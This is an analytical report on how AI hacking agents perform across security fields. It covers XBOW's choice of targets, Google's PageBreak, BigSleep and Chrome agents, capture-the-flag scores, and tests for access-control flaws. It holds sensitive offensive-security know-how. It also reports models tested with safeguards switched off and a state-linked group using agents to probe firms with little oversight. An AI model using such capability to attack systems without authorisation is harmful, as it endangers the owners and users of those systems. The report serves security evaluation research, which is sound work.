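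These surveys count people, not targets. Someone who tests 99 websites and one desktop program counts once in each group, so the true share of web targets could be higher than the surveys suggest. HackerOne's figures for valid reports are a closer measure of the mix of targets. The platform received about 84,900 valid reports from July 2024 to June 2025, and the 13 types of flaw that it lists separately make up 62% of them. Cross-site scripting is the most common, with 13,197 reports. None of the 13 is a memory-corruption flaw, though memory flaws may be spread over several smaller categories. Some of the 13, such as access-control flaws, also occur outside the web.

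Human hunters report mostly web flaws in bounty programmes that mostly cover websites, so it is not surprising that agents in the same programmes do too.

Some evidence suggests that the number of reports also depends on incentives as well as skill. HackerOne examined 68 cases in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%. Valid reports fell by an average of 22% between the 12 weeks before the cut and the 12 weeks after, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. The hunters' skill had presumably not declined in that time, and some may have moved to better-paid targets. However, HackerOne did not compare these programmes with similar ones that kept their bounties, so part of the fall may have had other causes.

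Published reports are an even narrower sample. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of access-control flaws in HackerOne reports, notes that these reports come only from organisations that run public programmes and choose to disclose hunters' findings. Developer tools are over-represented, while financial technology, health care and companies' internal APIs are under-represented. Even a study of web flaws alone would therefore have a biased mix of web applications.

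### How the mix affects the totals

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let w be the share of an agent's targets that are web applications, p its success rate on those targets and q its success rate on all others. The web's share of its findings is then:

w·p / (w·p + (1 − w)·q)

If the agent is equally good at both, p and q cancel out and the web's share of findings is simply w. The table gives the web's share of findings for some invented values:

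| Web share of targets | Equally good at both | Twice as good on other targets | Five times as good on other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% |

When 95% of targets are websites, an agent that is twice as good at attacking other targets still gets about 90% of its findings from websites. It would have to be 19 times as good at attacking other targets to get half of its findings from them.

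Inferring ability from findings is therefore unreliable unless w is known precisely. Suppose 95% of an agent's findings are web flaws. If 95% of its targets were web applications, it is equally good on web and other targets. If 90% were, it is about twice as good on the web, and if 98% were, it is about 2.6 times as good on everything else. The surveys of bug hunters are far too inaccurate to distinguish these cases.

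### How XBOW chose its targets

XBOW's agent is the most prominent example of autonomous systems doing best at web hacking, and its targets were almost entirely web applications. The company sells web testing and chose its early tests accordingly. It began with challenges from PortSwigger and PentesterLab, which both teach web security, and then commissioned 104 web exercises of its own. When it later searched Docker Hub for software to attack, it selected web applications from a library that also contains databases and other programs written in C and C++.

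On HackerOne, XBOW had hundreds of thousands of potential targets and too little money to attack them all. It first used language models, with some manual work, to extract the permitted targets from each programme's rules. This sometimes went wrong, and one programme that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. XBOW then expanded the list by finding more subdomains, which are separate sites under the same main address.

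Next, it scored each site on signals such as these:

- how the site looked, and which technologies it used
- whether it had a firewall or other protection against web attacks
- how it responded to requests, including any redirects
- whether it had a login form, and how many addresses on it the agent could reach

Large companies often run many copies of a site, for example to test changes before release, and a flaw in one copy is likely to exist in the others. XBOW grouped near-identical sites by comparing fingerprints of their text and screenshots of their pages. This let the agent spend its time on distinct sites, and probably kept XBOW from reporting the same flaw dozens of times.

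Nearly all of these signals apply only to websites, so w in the formula was close to 1, and the web's share of findings would have been close to 100% whatever the value of q. The HackerOne run therefore provides almost no information about how the agent would have done on other software. It is also a poor guide to the agent's success rate on typical websites, because XBOW chose the sites that looked most promising.

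Many products that are not websites have a web interface, so the boundary between web and other targets is partly a matter of definition. For example, XBOW found a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that connects employees to their company's internal network. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explained in the discussion on frontpage that it was a cross-site scripting flaw in the product's web portal.

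### Why there was so much cross-site scripting

The same reasoning applies to types of flaw. Dolan-Gavitt said that XBOW reported so much cross-site scripting because the flaw is so common. Figures from Wordfence (2026), which runs a bounty for WordPress software, give this some support, as cross-site scripting accounted for 123 of its 318 in-scope flaws in March 2026, or about 39%.

Cross-site scripting made up 52% of the flaws XBOW had reported from Docker Hub by August 2025, but only about 16% of valid reports on HackerOne. This could mean that XBOW's agent was unusually good at finding cross-site scripting.

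The gap may come mostly from the types of flaw that XBOW looked for. Access-control flaws are a large part of HackerOne's total, but XBOW did not name them among its findings. Five of HackerOne's types roughly match XBOW's list: cross-site scripting, information disclosure, SQL injection, server-side request forgery and code injection. Cross-site scripting makes up 54% of the valid reports in this group, almost the same as its share of XBOW's results on Docker Hub.

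This match is partly luck, since the categories correspond only loosely and the Docker Hub applications were different software. Still, an agent that wasn't especially good at finding cross-site scripting could easily have produced XBOW's results if it looked for the same types of flaw.

### PageBreak and the supply of flaws

An agent can find few flaws in a target either because it is bad at attacking that target or because the target has few flaws. Google's results with an agent called PageBreak suggest that the number of flaws in the target can matter a great deal.

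PageBreak looks for flaws in Google's own web applications. *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat* (Česáková, 2026) reports that Google began testing PageBreak in November 2025 and has used it as a full internal tool since January 2026. The agent proposes a way to attack an application, and a validator then tries the attack. Google says this leaves almost no false alarms for the types of flaw the validator can check.

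By September 2026, PageBreak had found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws. One involved a script that Google serves from a shared address. The server copied part of the request's address into the script it returned, but the cache treated requests that differed only in that part as the same. It could therefore have served an attacker's altered script to other users.

*Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that PageBreak found only two flaws in applications built on Google's high-assurance web framework. Such frameworks generally make the safe way of building a page the default, for example by automatically treating a visitor's input as text, so a programmer who forgets a check is much less likely to create a flaw. Google took the result as further evidence that safe design prevents more flaws than later repairs do.

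In the base-rate formula, p on real targets is roughly the number of flaws per application multiplied by the share of them that the agent finds. The agent and its validators were the same for both groups of applications, so the difference in findings probably came largely from the number of flaws available. If websites contain more easy flaws than browsers do, an agent could find more flaws per website without being any better at web hacking.

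But Google did not publish the number of applications in each group, and the result means little without it. Kern (2024), in *Software Security @Scale*, a lecture by a Google engineer, puts the number of the company's web and mobile applications and APIs in the hundreds or thousands. Suppose PageBreak tested 1,000 web applications and found 500 flaws in those that did not use the framework:

| Applications on the framework | Flaws per application on the framework | Flaws per other application |
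|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

In the first case, other applications average 250 times as many known flaws. In the last, the framework makes no difference. That case is extreme, and Google probably would not have drawn attention to a result from four applications, but the published figures do not rule it out.

Even if we knew the number of applications, the comparison would not be entirely fair. Applications on the framework may be newer or smaller, or Google's staff may have checked them more carefully beforehand. PageBreak could also be worse at finding the flaws that remain in them, because those flaws might be unusual. And because the 500 flaws are all cross-site scripting, they don't show how readily PageBreak finds other types.

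### Pointing agents at Chrome

If web vulnerabilities lead because companies mostly point their agents at web applications, agents pointed elsewhere should also find many flaws. Google built a system of agents to search the code of its Chrome browser. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports that versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security flaws between them. That is more than the previous 23 versions combined, so the average number of fixes per version rose at least 11-fold. Google confirmed that AI had driven the increase.

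This is strong evidence that AI found few flaws outside the web in 2025 partly because there was little searching there. It is weaker evidence that agents were already good at finding such flaws, because the rise in Chrome fixes began in April 2026, after models had improved a great deal. Better models and more searching probably both contributed to the rise. Running a 2025 model on the same code would help separate their effects.

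Chrome's total also depended on Google's ability to handle so many reports. *Chrome stronger with every update* describes how Google automatically sends each report to the right developer and uses groups of agents to help with repairs. Google estimates that its new process for sorting reports saves hundreds of developer hours a month.

Smaller projects cannot easily do this. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* mentions that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the project's bounty payments in January 2026 after complaining about poor AI-generated reports. Curl is written in C, so agents lost a well-known paid target outside the web.

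By September 2026, the kinds of flaws AI found no longer looked especially like those XBOW found. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google found AI-discovered flaws were more likely to allow remote code execution, which cross-site scripting does not normally allow. The comparison may be incomplete, however, because companies often fix flaws in their own websites without publishing them.

### Success rates on fixed tasks

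The mix of targets can explain why agents have found more web flaws, but it cannot by itself explain a higher success rate on a fixed set of web tasks. If researchers give an agent 50 web tasks and 50 memory tasks, they can measure its success rate on each type separately. Changing the mix to 90 web tasks and 10 memory tasks would change the total number solved, but not the expected success rate on either type.

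The choice of tasks can still affect these rates. Web tasks might be easier than memory tasks, or come from more familiar software. *BountyBench* (2025), for example, builds its tasks from flaws that earned bounties, so its mix depends on what organisations chose to reward. It also classifies every flaw using OWASP's list of the main risks to web applications, even though some came from general software such as curl.

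Benchmarks from testing companies can have a similar problem, because a good score is only a success rate on the kinds of target that the company selected. Ethiack, which sells automated testing, released EthiBench, which compares an agent's report with 108 flaws that experts had already identified. PentesterLab (2026) considers this better than counting captured flags, because it measures whether the agent found the flaws that were there, but warns that the targets are deliberately vulnerable and that the experts' list may be incomplete.

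A biased mix can also create a real difference in ability over time. A company that spends two years attacking websites will build web tools, write validators for web flaws and collect records of successful web attacks for training. Its agent may then do better on web tasks than on memory tasks of equal difficulty. The higher success rate would result from the company's earlier choice of targets, not from web applications being inherently easier for language models.

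General-purpose agents are therefore a better test of this explanation than XBOW's agent. If the choice of targets explains the whole lead in web hacking, an agent that nobody has adapted to web testing should do about as well on other tasks as on web tasks of similar difficulty.

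## Does the web lead hold when fields are compared on equal terms?

Capture-the-flag challenges are one way to check whether the web lead holds when tasks in other fields are equally hard. They cover web hacking, cryptography, reverse engineering and binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs, usually through memory flaws).

Such challenges measure how often an agent produces a working exploit. They don't measure how many flaws agents find in real software, or how much agents can do against live systems without human help. By late 2026, the web no longer clearly led in working exploits or flaws found, but agents still needed the least human help there.

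### Claude Opus 4 by field

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives scores for 58 challenges in five fields. Anthropic roughly estimates that an easy challenge takes a person less than an hour and a half, a medium one up to four hours, and a hard one much longer. The model had 30 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once.

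| Field | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Binary exploitation | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Reverse engineering | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Networks | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | – | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Cryptography | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The web's large lead in the last column came on an easier set of challenges. Of the 15 web challenges, 11 were easy, compared with 7 of the 22 in cryptography. On medium and hard challenges together, Opus 4 solved between 25% and 33% in every field, and its 25% on the web was no better than its score on binary exploitation.

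We can correct for this by giving each field the same mix of difficulty. The four fields with challenges at all three levels had 28 easy, 12 medium and 14 hard ones in total. If a model's success rates in a field are e, m and h at the three levels, its adjusted score for that field is (28e + 12m + 14h) / 54. That gives 63% for the web, 57% for reverse engineering, 53% for binary exploitation and 43% for cryptography. The web's lead over binary exploitation falls from 24 percentage points to 10.

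The adjusted scores are fragile because some categories contain very few challenges. Reverse engineering had only one hard challenge, which Opus 4 solved. If the model had failed, the field's adjusted score would have been 31% instead of 57%.

The easy challenges give some evidence of a real web lead. Opus 4 solved all 11 easy web challenges but only 11 of the 17 in binary exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography. If it had been equally likely to fail any of these 28 challenges, all six failures would have fallen outside the web only about 3% of the time. The evidence for a lead over binary exploitation alone is much weaker. Opus 4 solved four of the five easy binary exploitation challenges, and if it had been equally likely to fail any of the 16 web and binary exploitation challenges, its one failure would have been in binary exploitation about 31% of the time.

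Allowing 30 attempts also hides differences in reliability. A model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 30, so it would usually get the same credit as a model that succeeds every time.

Anthropic called web exploitation "more forgiving" than other fields, because a tester can try attacks locally and mistakes have smaller consequences. This is close to the feedback explanation and could account for a lead on easy challenges. It does not explain why the lead disappeared on harder ones, although four harder web challenges are too few to confirm that it did.

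### Why the ranking of fields keeps changing

Results on NYU CTF Bench, a set of older competition challenges, have the same problem. Lee and colleagues gave their models and agent systems three attempts at each of 180 challenges and broke down the scores by field. On average, the agents solved 18.4% of reverse engineering challenges, 17.8% of web challenges, 10.8% of binary exploitation challenges and 10.3% of cryptography challenges.

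Judging by the percentages, only 15 of the challenges were about the web, compared with 34 in binary exploitation, 47 in reverse engineering and 50 in cryptography. Solving one more web challenge would raise a system's web score by almost seven percentage points, so the web's lead over binary exploitation amounts to about one challenge.

Cryptography came near the bottom in that test, but *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that it suited agents best and that reverse engineering was among the hardest fields. Agents did best when they could read a few files, write a program and run it, which is how many cryptography challenges work. The newer models may also have been better at mathematics. A field's rank seems to depend heavily on which challenges the organisers wrote and which models took part.

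Another way to allow for difficulty is to compare agents with people on the same challenges. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) did this for CAI, a security agent:

| Field | CAI's total time | People's total time | CAI's speed relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 9 minutes | 8 hours 41 minutes | 56 times as fast |
| Binary exploitation | 27 hours 36 minutes | 21 hours 30 minutes | 0.77 times as fast |

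CAI was slower still at cryptography, at 0.47 times human speed. This comparison is probably the best evidence for a real web lead, because human times roughly measure difficulty and the gap is very large. But a single challenge that takes an agent many hours can distort the total time, and speed doesn't measure the share of challenges solved. People may also be slow at web challenges because they have to send many requests by hand.

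### When every field scores zero or 100%

A test can show that a system is stronger in one field than another only if its tasks are neither too hard nor too easy. In April 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF, a difficult competition with binary exploitation, reverse engineering and web challenges. Claude solved none of them, so the result doesn't show whether it was stronger at web challenges than at the others.

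In 2025, Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges, with 30 attempts at each. A year later, many tests had become too easy. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 100% on the 35 Cybench challenges Anthropic ran, counting single attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100%. Because such models now get perfect scores, Cybench can no longer show whether they are better at web hacking than at other kinds of hacking.

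Refusals make some newer scores hard to interpret. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% because it refused 90.6% of attempts. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. If a model refused binary exploitation tasks more often than web tasks, it would score better on web tasks even if it were equally skilled at both.

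Binary exploitation has nevertheless caught up a great deal. Researchers at the University of Warwick concluded in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that AI could now reliably solve easy and intermediate challenges in web hacking, cryptography and binary exploitation. They thought AI had taken longest to make progress in binary exploitation, but had then improved fastest there. Early models could not make much sense of compiled programs or operate a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Once agents could use these tools and read the output, the obstacle mostly disappeared.

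The same researchers noted that early models could hold only about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once, often too few for a whole challenge. By early 2026 some could hold nearly a million, and players reported a sharp improvement in January and February. At Insomni'hack, a competition early that year, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three would be awkward for an agent in any field, as they involved a file of about eight gigabytes, a game on a physical console and persuading the organisers in person.

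The Warwick study relies partly on observation and three interviews, but scores on memory flaws are consistent with its findings. *Feyospace-v1* cites developer-reported scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview on CyberGym, where an agent must trigger a known memory flaw. Triggering a flaw is easier than exploiting it, so these scores do not show that memory exploits are as easy as web exploits.

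Agents have also improved at attacking networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American government test from July 2026, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts, with their system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed it once.

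Agents still fail at many web tasks. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, solved 92.3% of XBOW's exercises but only 28% (31 of 110) of *AgentCyberRange*'s tasks in realistic web applications. This 64-point gap within one field is larger than any gap between fields in Opus 4's scores.

A convincing test for late 2026 would give one strong model many medium-difficulty challenges in each field, and check that people found them about equally hard across fields. Without such a test, a modest web lead is still possible, but the large leads in older tests are poor evidence for it.

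### BigSleep and Fuzzilli

Agents now find flaws about as well as specialised tools in at least one difficult piece of real software outside the web. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two systems that Google uses on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. BigSleep is a language-model agent that reviews new code once a day and writes a test case for each flaw it finds. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built specifically for JavaScript engines. Fuzzers generate unusual inputs and watch for crashes.

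Groß, who works for Google's Project Zero security team, counted the reports from April to September 2026:

| Reports counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

BigSleep leads on the first count, but many of its early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli leads on the second, but its total includes many duplicates that the reporting system missed. The last count also leaves out reports of intended behaviour. Groß considers 45 against 37 roughly a tie and did not try to compare costs.

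He also gives two estimates of the overlap between the tools. Matching the specific flaws each tool reported gives 25%. This method tends to underestimate overlap, probably because developers may fix a flaw that one tool reports before the other can find it. Project Zero therefore ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both approaches could have found, and got an overlap of about 60%.

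To see what the difference means, suppose that overlap is the share of all distinct flaws that both tools find. Applied to the 45 and 37 flaws, the two estimates give roughly these numbers:

| Overlap | Found by both | BigSleep only | Fuzzilli only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 29 | 21 |
| 60% | 31 | 14 | 6 |

On either estimate, BigSleep finds flaws that Fuzzilli misses, even though Fuzzilli is designed for programs like V8. Groß recommends using both tools. The study does not compare V8 with websites, but its results strongly suggest that agents are good at finding more than web flaws.

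### Browsers and operating systems

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Chrome's security team came to use language models to find flaws. In 2023 the team used them to help fuzzers test more of the code. The Naptime project gave models specialised research tools in 2024, and in 2025 BigSleep found flaws in V8 and Chrome's graphics code. In early 2026 the team built a system of Gemini agents to search the rest of the browser.

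One flaw these agents found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the process that displays a web page could use the flaw to trick the browser into reading local files. From this description, it sounds more like a missing permission check than a buffer overflow, so some of the agents' success with browsers may come from the same skills that help them with web applications.

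The team later gave the agents a knowledge base that included Chrome's earlier published flaws and the full history of its code. An agent hunting bugs on an unfamiliar website has neither, and XBOW's agent had much less information on HackerOne than Chrome's agents did. The Chrome results may therefore overstate how well an agent would do against a browser whose code it could not read.

The web no longer leads in total flaws, even within Google. Google fixed 1,072 flaws in two versions of Chrome, while PageBreak found about 500 in the company's web applications. The totals are not directly comparable, because people and fuzzers found some of the Chrome flaws and Google may have spent far more on searching Chrome.

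Anthropic's Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and browser, which also suggests that agents no longer succeed only on the web. The model succeeded on 18 of the 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench, which is better evidence of how often an agent can finish an exploit because that test also counts failures.

### Google's analysis of AI-discovered flaws

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, a broader analysis of flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue. The analysis concluded that AI was changing the types of flaw people discover as well as the pace of discovery.

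Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that 50% of the flaws Google thought AI had probably discovered allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the probable AI discoveries as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the other flaws. However, Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* that the share of high-risk flaws was similar in both groups, at 3% or 4%.

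Automatically created catalogue entries in the comparison group do not explain the gap. Antipov notes that some open-source projects create entries this way, and that about 5,000 entries from January to August mentioned the Linux kernel. Google's figures imply about 61,000 entries over those months. Even if none of the 5,000 kernel flaws allowed remote code execution, leaving them out would raise the share of flaws in the comparison group that did from 26% to only about 28%.

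Google mainly attributes the pattern to researchers choosing different targets for AI. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, quotes Google's view that the pattern "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems". Antipov describes these targets as critical components such as C and C++ libraries and hypervisors, the programs that run virtual computers. XBOW's results had the same bias, but towards web flaws instead of memory flaws.

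Remote code execution does not always involve memory corruption. Google's main example, which Hacktron's agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, is an injection flaw that let an outsider's input run as an operating-system command. The higher share of remote code execution therefore doesn't show how far AI has moved from injection flaws to memory flaws.

The catalogue also undercounts AI's web findings, possibly including PageBreak's, because companies often fix their own online services without requesting an entry. Entries have no standard label to show that AI found a flaw, so Google had to infer which ones it had found.

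The number of flaws AI finds is also a poor guide to how many of them attackers exploit. The Next Web reports that the security company VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026. Public records probably capture only a small part of what AI finds, since Anthropic's Project Glasswing alone had verified 129,000 flaws by October.

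### Where agents need the least help

The clearest remaining web lead is in how much agents can do alone. XBOW had built an agent that found web flaws on HackerOne without human help, but its researchers guided the agents that worked on its Chrome exploit. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) explains that the researchers divided the work into narrower searches that ran in parallel, instead of asking one agent to produce the whole exploit. They also questioned the agents' results, redirected searches and prepared alternatives in case one piece failed.

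The work was still fast. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months for an exploit of this kind. XBOW's first attempt took two months, and the one that won Google's $250,000 reward took six days and cost about $40,000 in model usage.

Adam Kues's WordPress exploit used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but needed only one long prompt and two follow-up requests. It cost $25. The Chrome exploit cost roughly 1,600 times as much, although subscription usage and direct charges are not really comparable.

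The Chrome target was harder than the WordPress one. The Chrome exploit had to combine three flaws to get past two layers of protection, whereas the WordPress exploit began with a single injection flaw and then used ordinary features of the software. XBOW was also competing for a reward and had reason to pay for many searches at once. The comparison shows that people still had to organise the work on a top browser exploit, but not how much of the difference came from the field and how much from the difficulty of the target.

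Finding browser flaws needs less supervision than exploiting them. BigSleep reviews V8's new code every day, and Google's systems automatically check the resulting crashes and file the reports. But BigSleep has the source code and does not attack anyone's computer.

Agents also have a longer record of attacking live web applications, including the fully automated attacks by exploit_agent that Riley described. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a broader use of agents, in which a group linked to China used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, to probe a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with little human oversight. Probing is only reconnaissance, and the report does not show that the agents completed an exploit alone.

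Part of this lead may come from easier access to live targets rather than from the agents' skill. Websites are easy to reach, and bug bounties allow live tests on them. A browser exploit usually works only when a victim opens a page, and researchers normally test it on their own machines. Websites could therefore remain the easiest live targets even if agents become just as good at writing memory exploits.

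## Do injection, access-control and logic flaws yield equally?

Injection, access-control and logic flaws occur in the same applications and languages, and agents attack them with the same tools. They differ mainly in how easily a program can check that an attack worked. If quick and certain feedback explains agents' success on the web, agents should do best on injection flaws, worse on access-control flaws and worst on logic flaws. If web development skill explains it, the gaps should be small, because developers write login checks and discount rules as routinely as database commands. If training data explains it, agents should do best on whichever kind people have written about most. That is probably injection, so this comparison does little to separate the effect of training data from that of feedback.

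Agents do about as well on access-control flaws as on injection flaws in exercises with a hidden flag. In real applications without a flag, they miss most access-control and logic flaws unless someone organises the search.

### Why only injection has a general rule

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compares two functions in one invoicing application. Both require the visitor to log in. The first allows SQL injection, which would be a flaw in any application because no owner wants visitors to rewrite database commands. The second returns whichever invoice the visitor requests, which is a flaw only because each invoice belongs to one account. If all users shared their invoices, the same code would be correct.

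Duarte and colleagues write the missing rule as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds if user u may act on resource r. An access-control flaw lets through a request for which permitted(u, r) is false. Each application has its own such relation, often recorded only in the code that is supposed to enforce it.

Conventional scanners therefore have little information they can use to detect access-control flaws. Duarte and colleagues ran CodeQL and Semgrep on applications with 30 known flaws of this kind. Semgrep produced 6,398 reports, but neither scanner found any of the 30.

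Reading one function is not enough either, because the check may be in another file. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists five common ways to control access. The code can compare the record's owner with the visitor, search only the visitor's own records, call a permission function, check that the record belongs to something the visitor may see, or restrict the whole page to certain roles.

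An access check can also look right and restrict nothing. Yang, Kang and colleagues found one like this in a business-intelligence platform's function for deleting access tokens. The function checks whether the user may delete a token, but it treats the token as the user's own instead of looking up the real owner. The check always passes, so any user who learns a token's identifier can delete it. The researchers' language model reported no flaw in this code and, when asked whether anything restricted the deletion, cited the useless check.

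### A test with two accounts

If the application is running, a tester can compare what different accounts are able to see. In the teapot shop, the test might go like this:

1. The tester opens accounts for two customers, Anna and Ben, and places an order as Anna with a secret word in the delivery note.
2. Logged in as Anna, the tester requests the order page and confirms that it contains the secret.
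3. The tester sends the same request with Ben's cookie.
4. The tester sends it again with no cookie, to see whether the page is public.

If the secret appears for Ben but not for the logged-out visitor, the shop probably has an access-control flaw. But the test assumes that Ben should not see Anna's order, and it can go wrong in several ways:

| What happens | Likely verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
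| Anna has shared the page with Ben | Flaw | No flaw |
| Ben gains legitimate access during the test | Flaw | No flaw |
| The server sends Ben a success code with an error page | Flaw, if the test reads only the code | No flaw |
| Ben's request changes Anna's order, but the response does not show it | No flaw | Flaw |
| The tester deletes the order before trying as Ben | No flaw | Unknown |
| Customers are kept out, but a supplier's account can open the order | No flaw | Flaw |

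Pages meant for sharing are a problem even for careful tools. Yang, Kang and colleagues excluded share links, which let anyone with the link open a page, from their study. *BACFuzz* (2025) describes a false alarm that the tool itself caused in SMF, a forum program. The test user could read one topic at the start, but the tool's requests then created a second topic for that user, and the tool reported access to it as a flaw.

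Language models make similar mistakes. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 132 real flaws. In UnoPim, a product catalogue program, an agent running MiniMax M2.5 took a success code as proof of a break-in, although the page contained the error "401 Unauthorized". In Better Auth, a login library, GLM 5.2 deleted a passkey as its owner before trying to delete it as another user, so the second attempt could not test whether other users were blocked.

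Larger applications also need many more than two accounts. The applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes. With four roles, there are 16 combinations of who owns a record and who requests it, so 220 routes would need up to 3,520 tests. An agent can easily send that many requests, but someone still has to know the correct response to each.

Sometimes the server's response doesn't reveal an access-control flaw. In Graylog, a program for managing logs, a user with read-only access could create an access token for an administrator. The server responded just as it did when users created tokens for themselves, so a checker had to compare the user who sent the request with the owner of the new token to detect the flaw.

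Yang, Xu and colleagues built a check of this kind for each of their 132 flaws, using the published advisory and patch. The main evidence was a change in the application's stored data in 59 cases, protected content in a response in another 59, and some other effect in 14. So access-control and logic flaws can have reliable checks. But the researchers wrote each check for a flaw they already knew, whereas a validator for cross-site scripting works on sites its author has never seen.

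### Logic flaws and the owner's intent

A second account often doesn't help with a logic flaw. A customer who redeems a discount twice uses only their own account and order. A program can easily confirm that the price fell twice, but it can't confirm whether the shop meant to allow this, since some shops let customers combine discounts.

David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, do not promise that their system, MAPTA, reports logic flaws without false alarms. Steps that seem to bypass a permission check may be intended under conditions the tester cannot see.

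Wang, Görz and colleagues (2025) make the same contrast with memory flaws in *Anota*. A sanitizer can detect a memory error without knowing what the program is for, but it misses most logic flaws because they depend on the application's purpose. *Anota* therefore relies on people to annotate the code with its intended behaviour, so that a tool can check for violations automatically.

An agent can instead guess the rule, but a rule unique to one company is much harder to guess than a common one, such as allowing each discount to be used only once.

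### Success by class on XBOW's exercises

Several teams have published results by vulnerability class for XBOW's 104 web exercises. MAPTA normally uses several agents, but on these exercises a single agent, powered by GPT-5, ran commands and scripts. In *AWE*, Jaswal and Baghel (2026) built a system with a separate procedure for each type of injection and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than GPT-5. Dhakal and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex through the exercises twice with each model, so the Codex counts below are out of twice as many attempts.

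The Codex figures in the table are calculated from the percentages that Dhakal and colleagues report. A dash means the study gives no separate figure.

| Kind of flaw | MAPTA, GPT-5 | AWE, Sonnet 4 | Codex, GPT-5 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 13 of 23 | 20 of 23 | 33 of 46 | 44 of 46 |
| SQL injection | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Blind SQL injection | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – | – |
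| Template injection | 11 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 13 of 26 | 24 of 26 |
| Command injection | 6 of 8 | 5 of 11 | 15 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Access control | 24 of 29 | – | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Business logic | – | – | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

In template injection, the server treats input as part of the template it builds pages from, and in command injection, it treats input as an operating-system command. The access-control row for Codex covers only exercises like the teapot shop's order page, where the attacker changes a reference to a record. MAPTA's row is broader and includes path traversal, which is closer to an input-handling flaw.

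Agents did surprisingly well on access control. MAPTA solved 83% of the access-control exercises but only 57% of the cross-site scripting ones. If the two classes were equally hard, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Codex with GPT-5 did about equally well on both classes, and with GPT-5.5 it solved every access-control exercise in both passes. It also did well on business logic, although that class has only seven exercises. Many exercises count towards more than one class.

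Effort was also similar. *Mako* (2026), which describes another web hacking agent, reports a median of 7 turns for cross-site scripting exercises and 8 for those that involve changing record references. The only NoSQL injection exercise took 24 turns.

The flags in these exercises make the results weaker evidence against the feedback explanation than they seem. An exercise's author has already decided what the visitor should not see and put a flag there. Finding the flag in a stranger's order confirms that the attack succeeded, so the agent does not have to work out who may see the order. This removes most of access control's disadvantage. The results still show that agents can carry out these attacks, so lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the absence of access control from XBOW's list of finds on HackerOne.

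Blind SQL injection is a better test of the feedback explanation because it is the same flaw with less information. The site shows neither data nor errors, so the attacker has to infer each answer, for example from how long the server takes to respond. MAPTA solved five of six ordinary SQL injection exercises and none of the three blind ones. This fits the feedback explanation, but three exercises are very few, and Jaswal and Baghel instead report that MAPTA solved all six ordinary exercises and one of the three blind ones.

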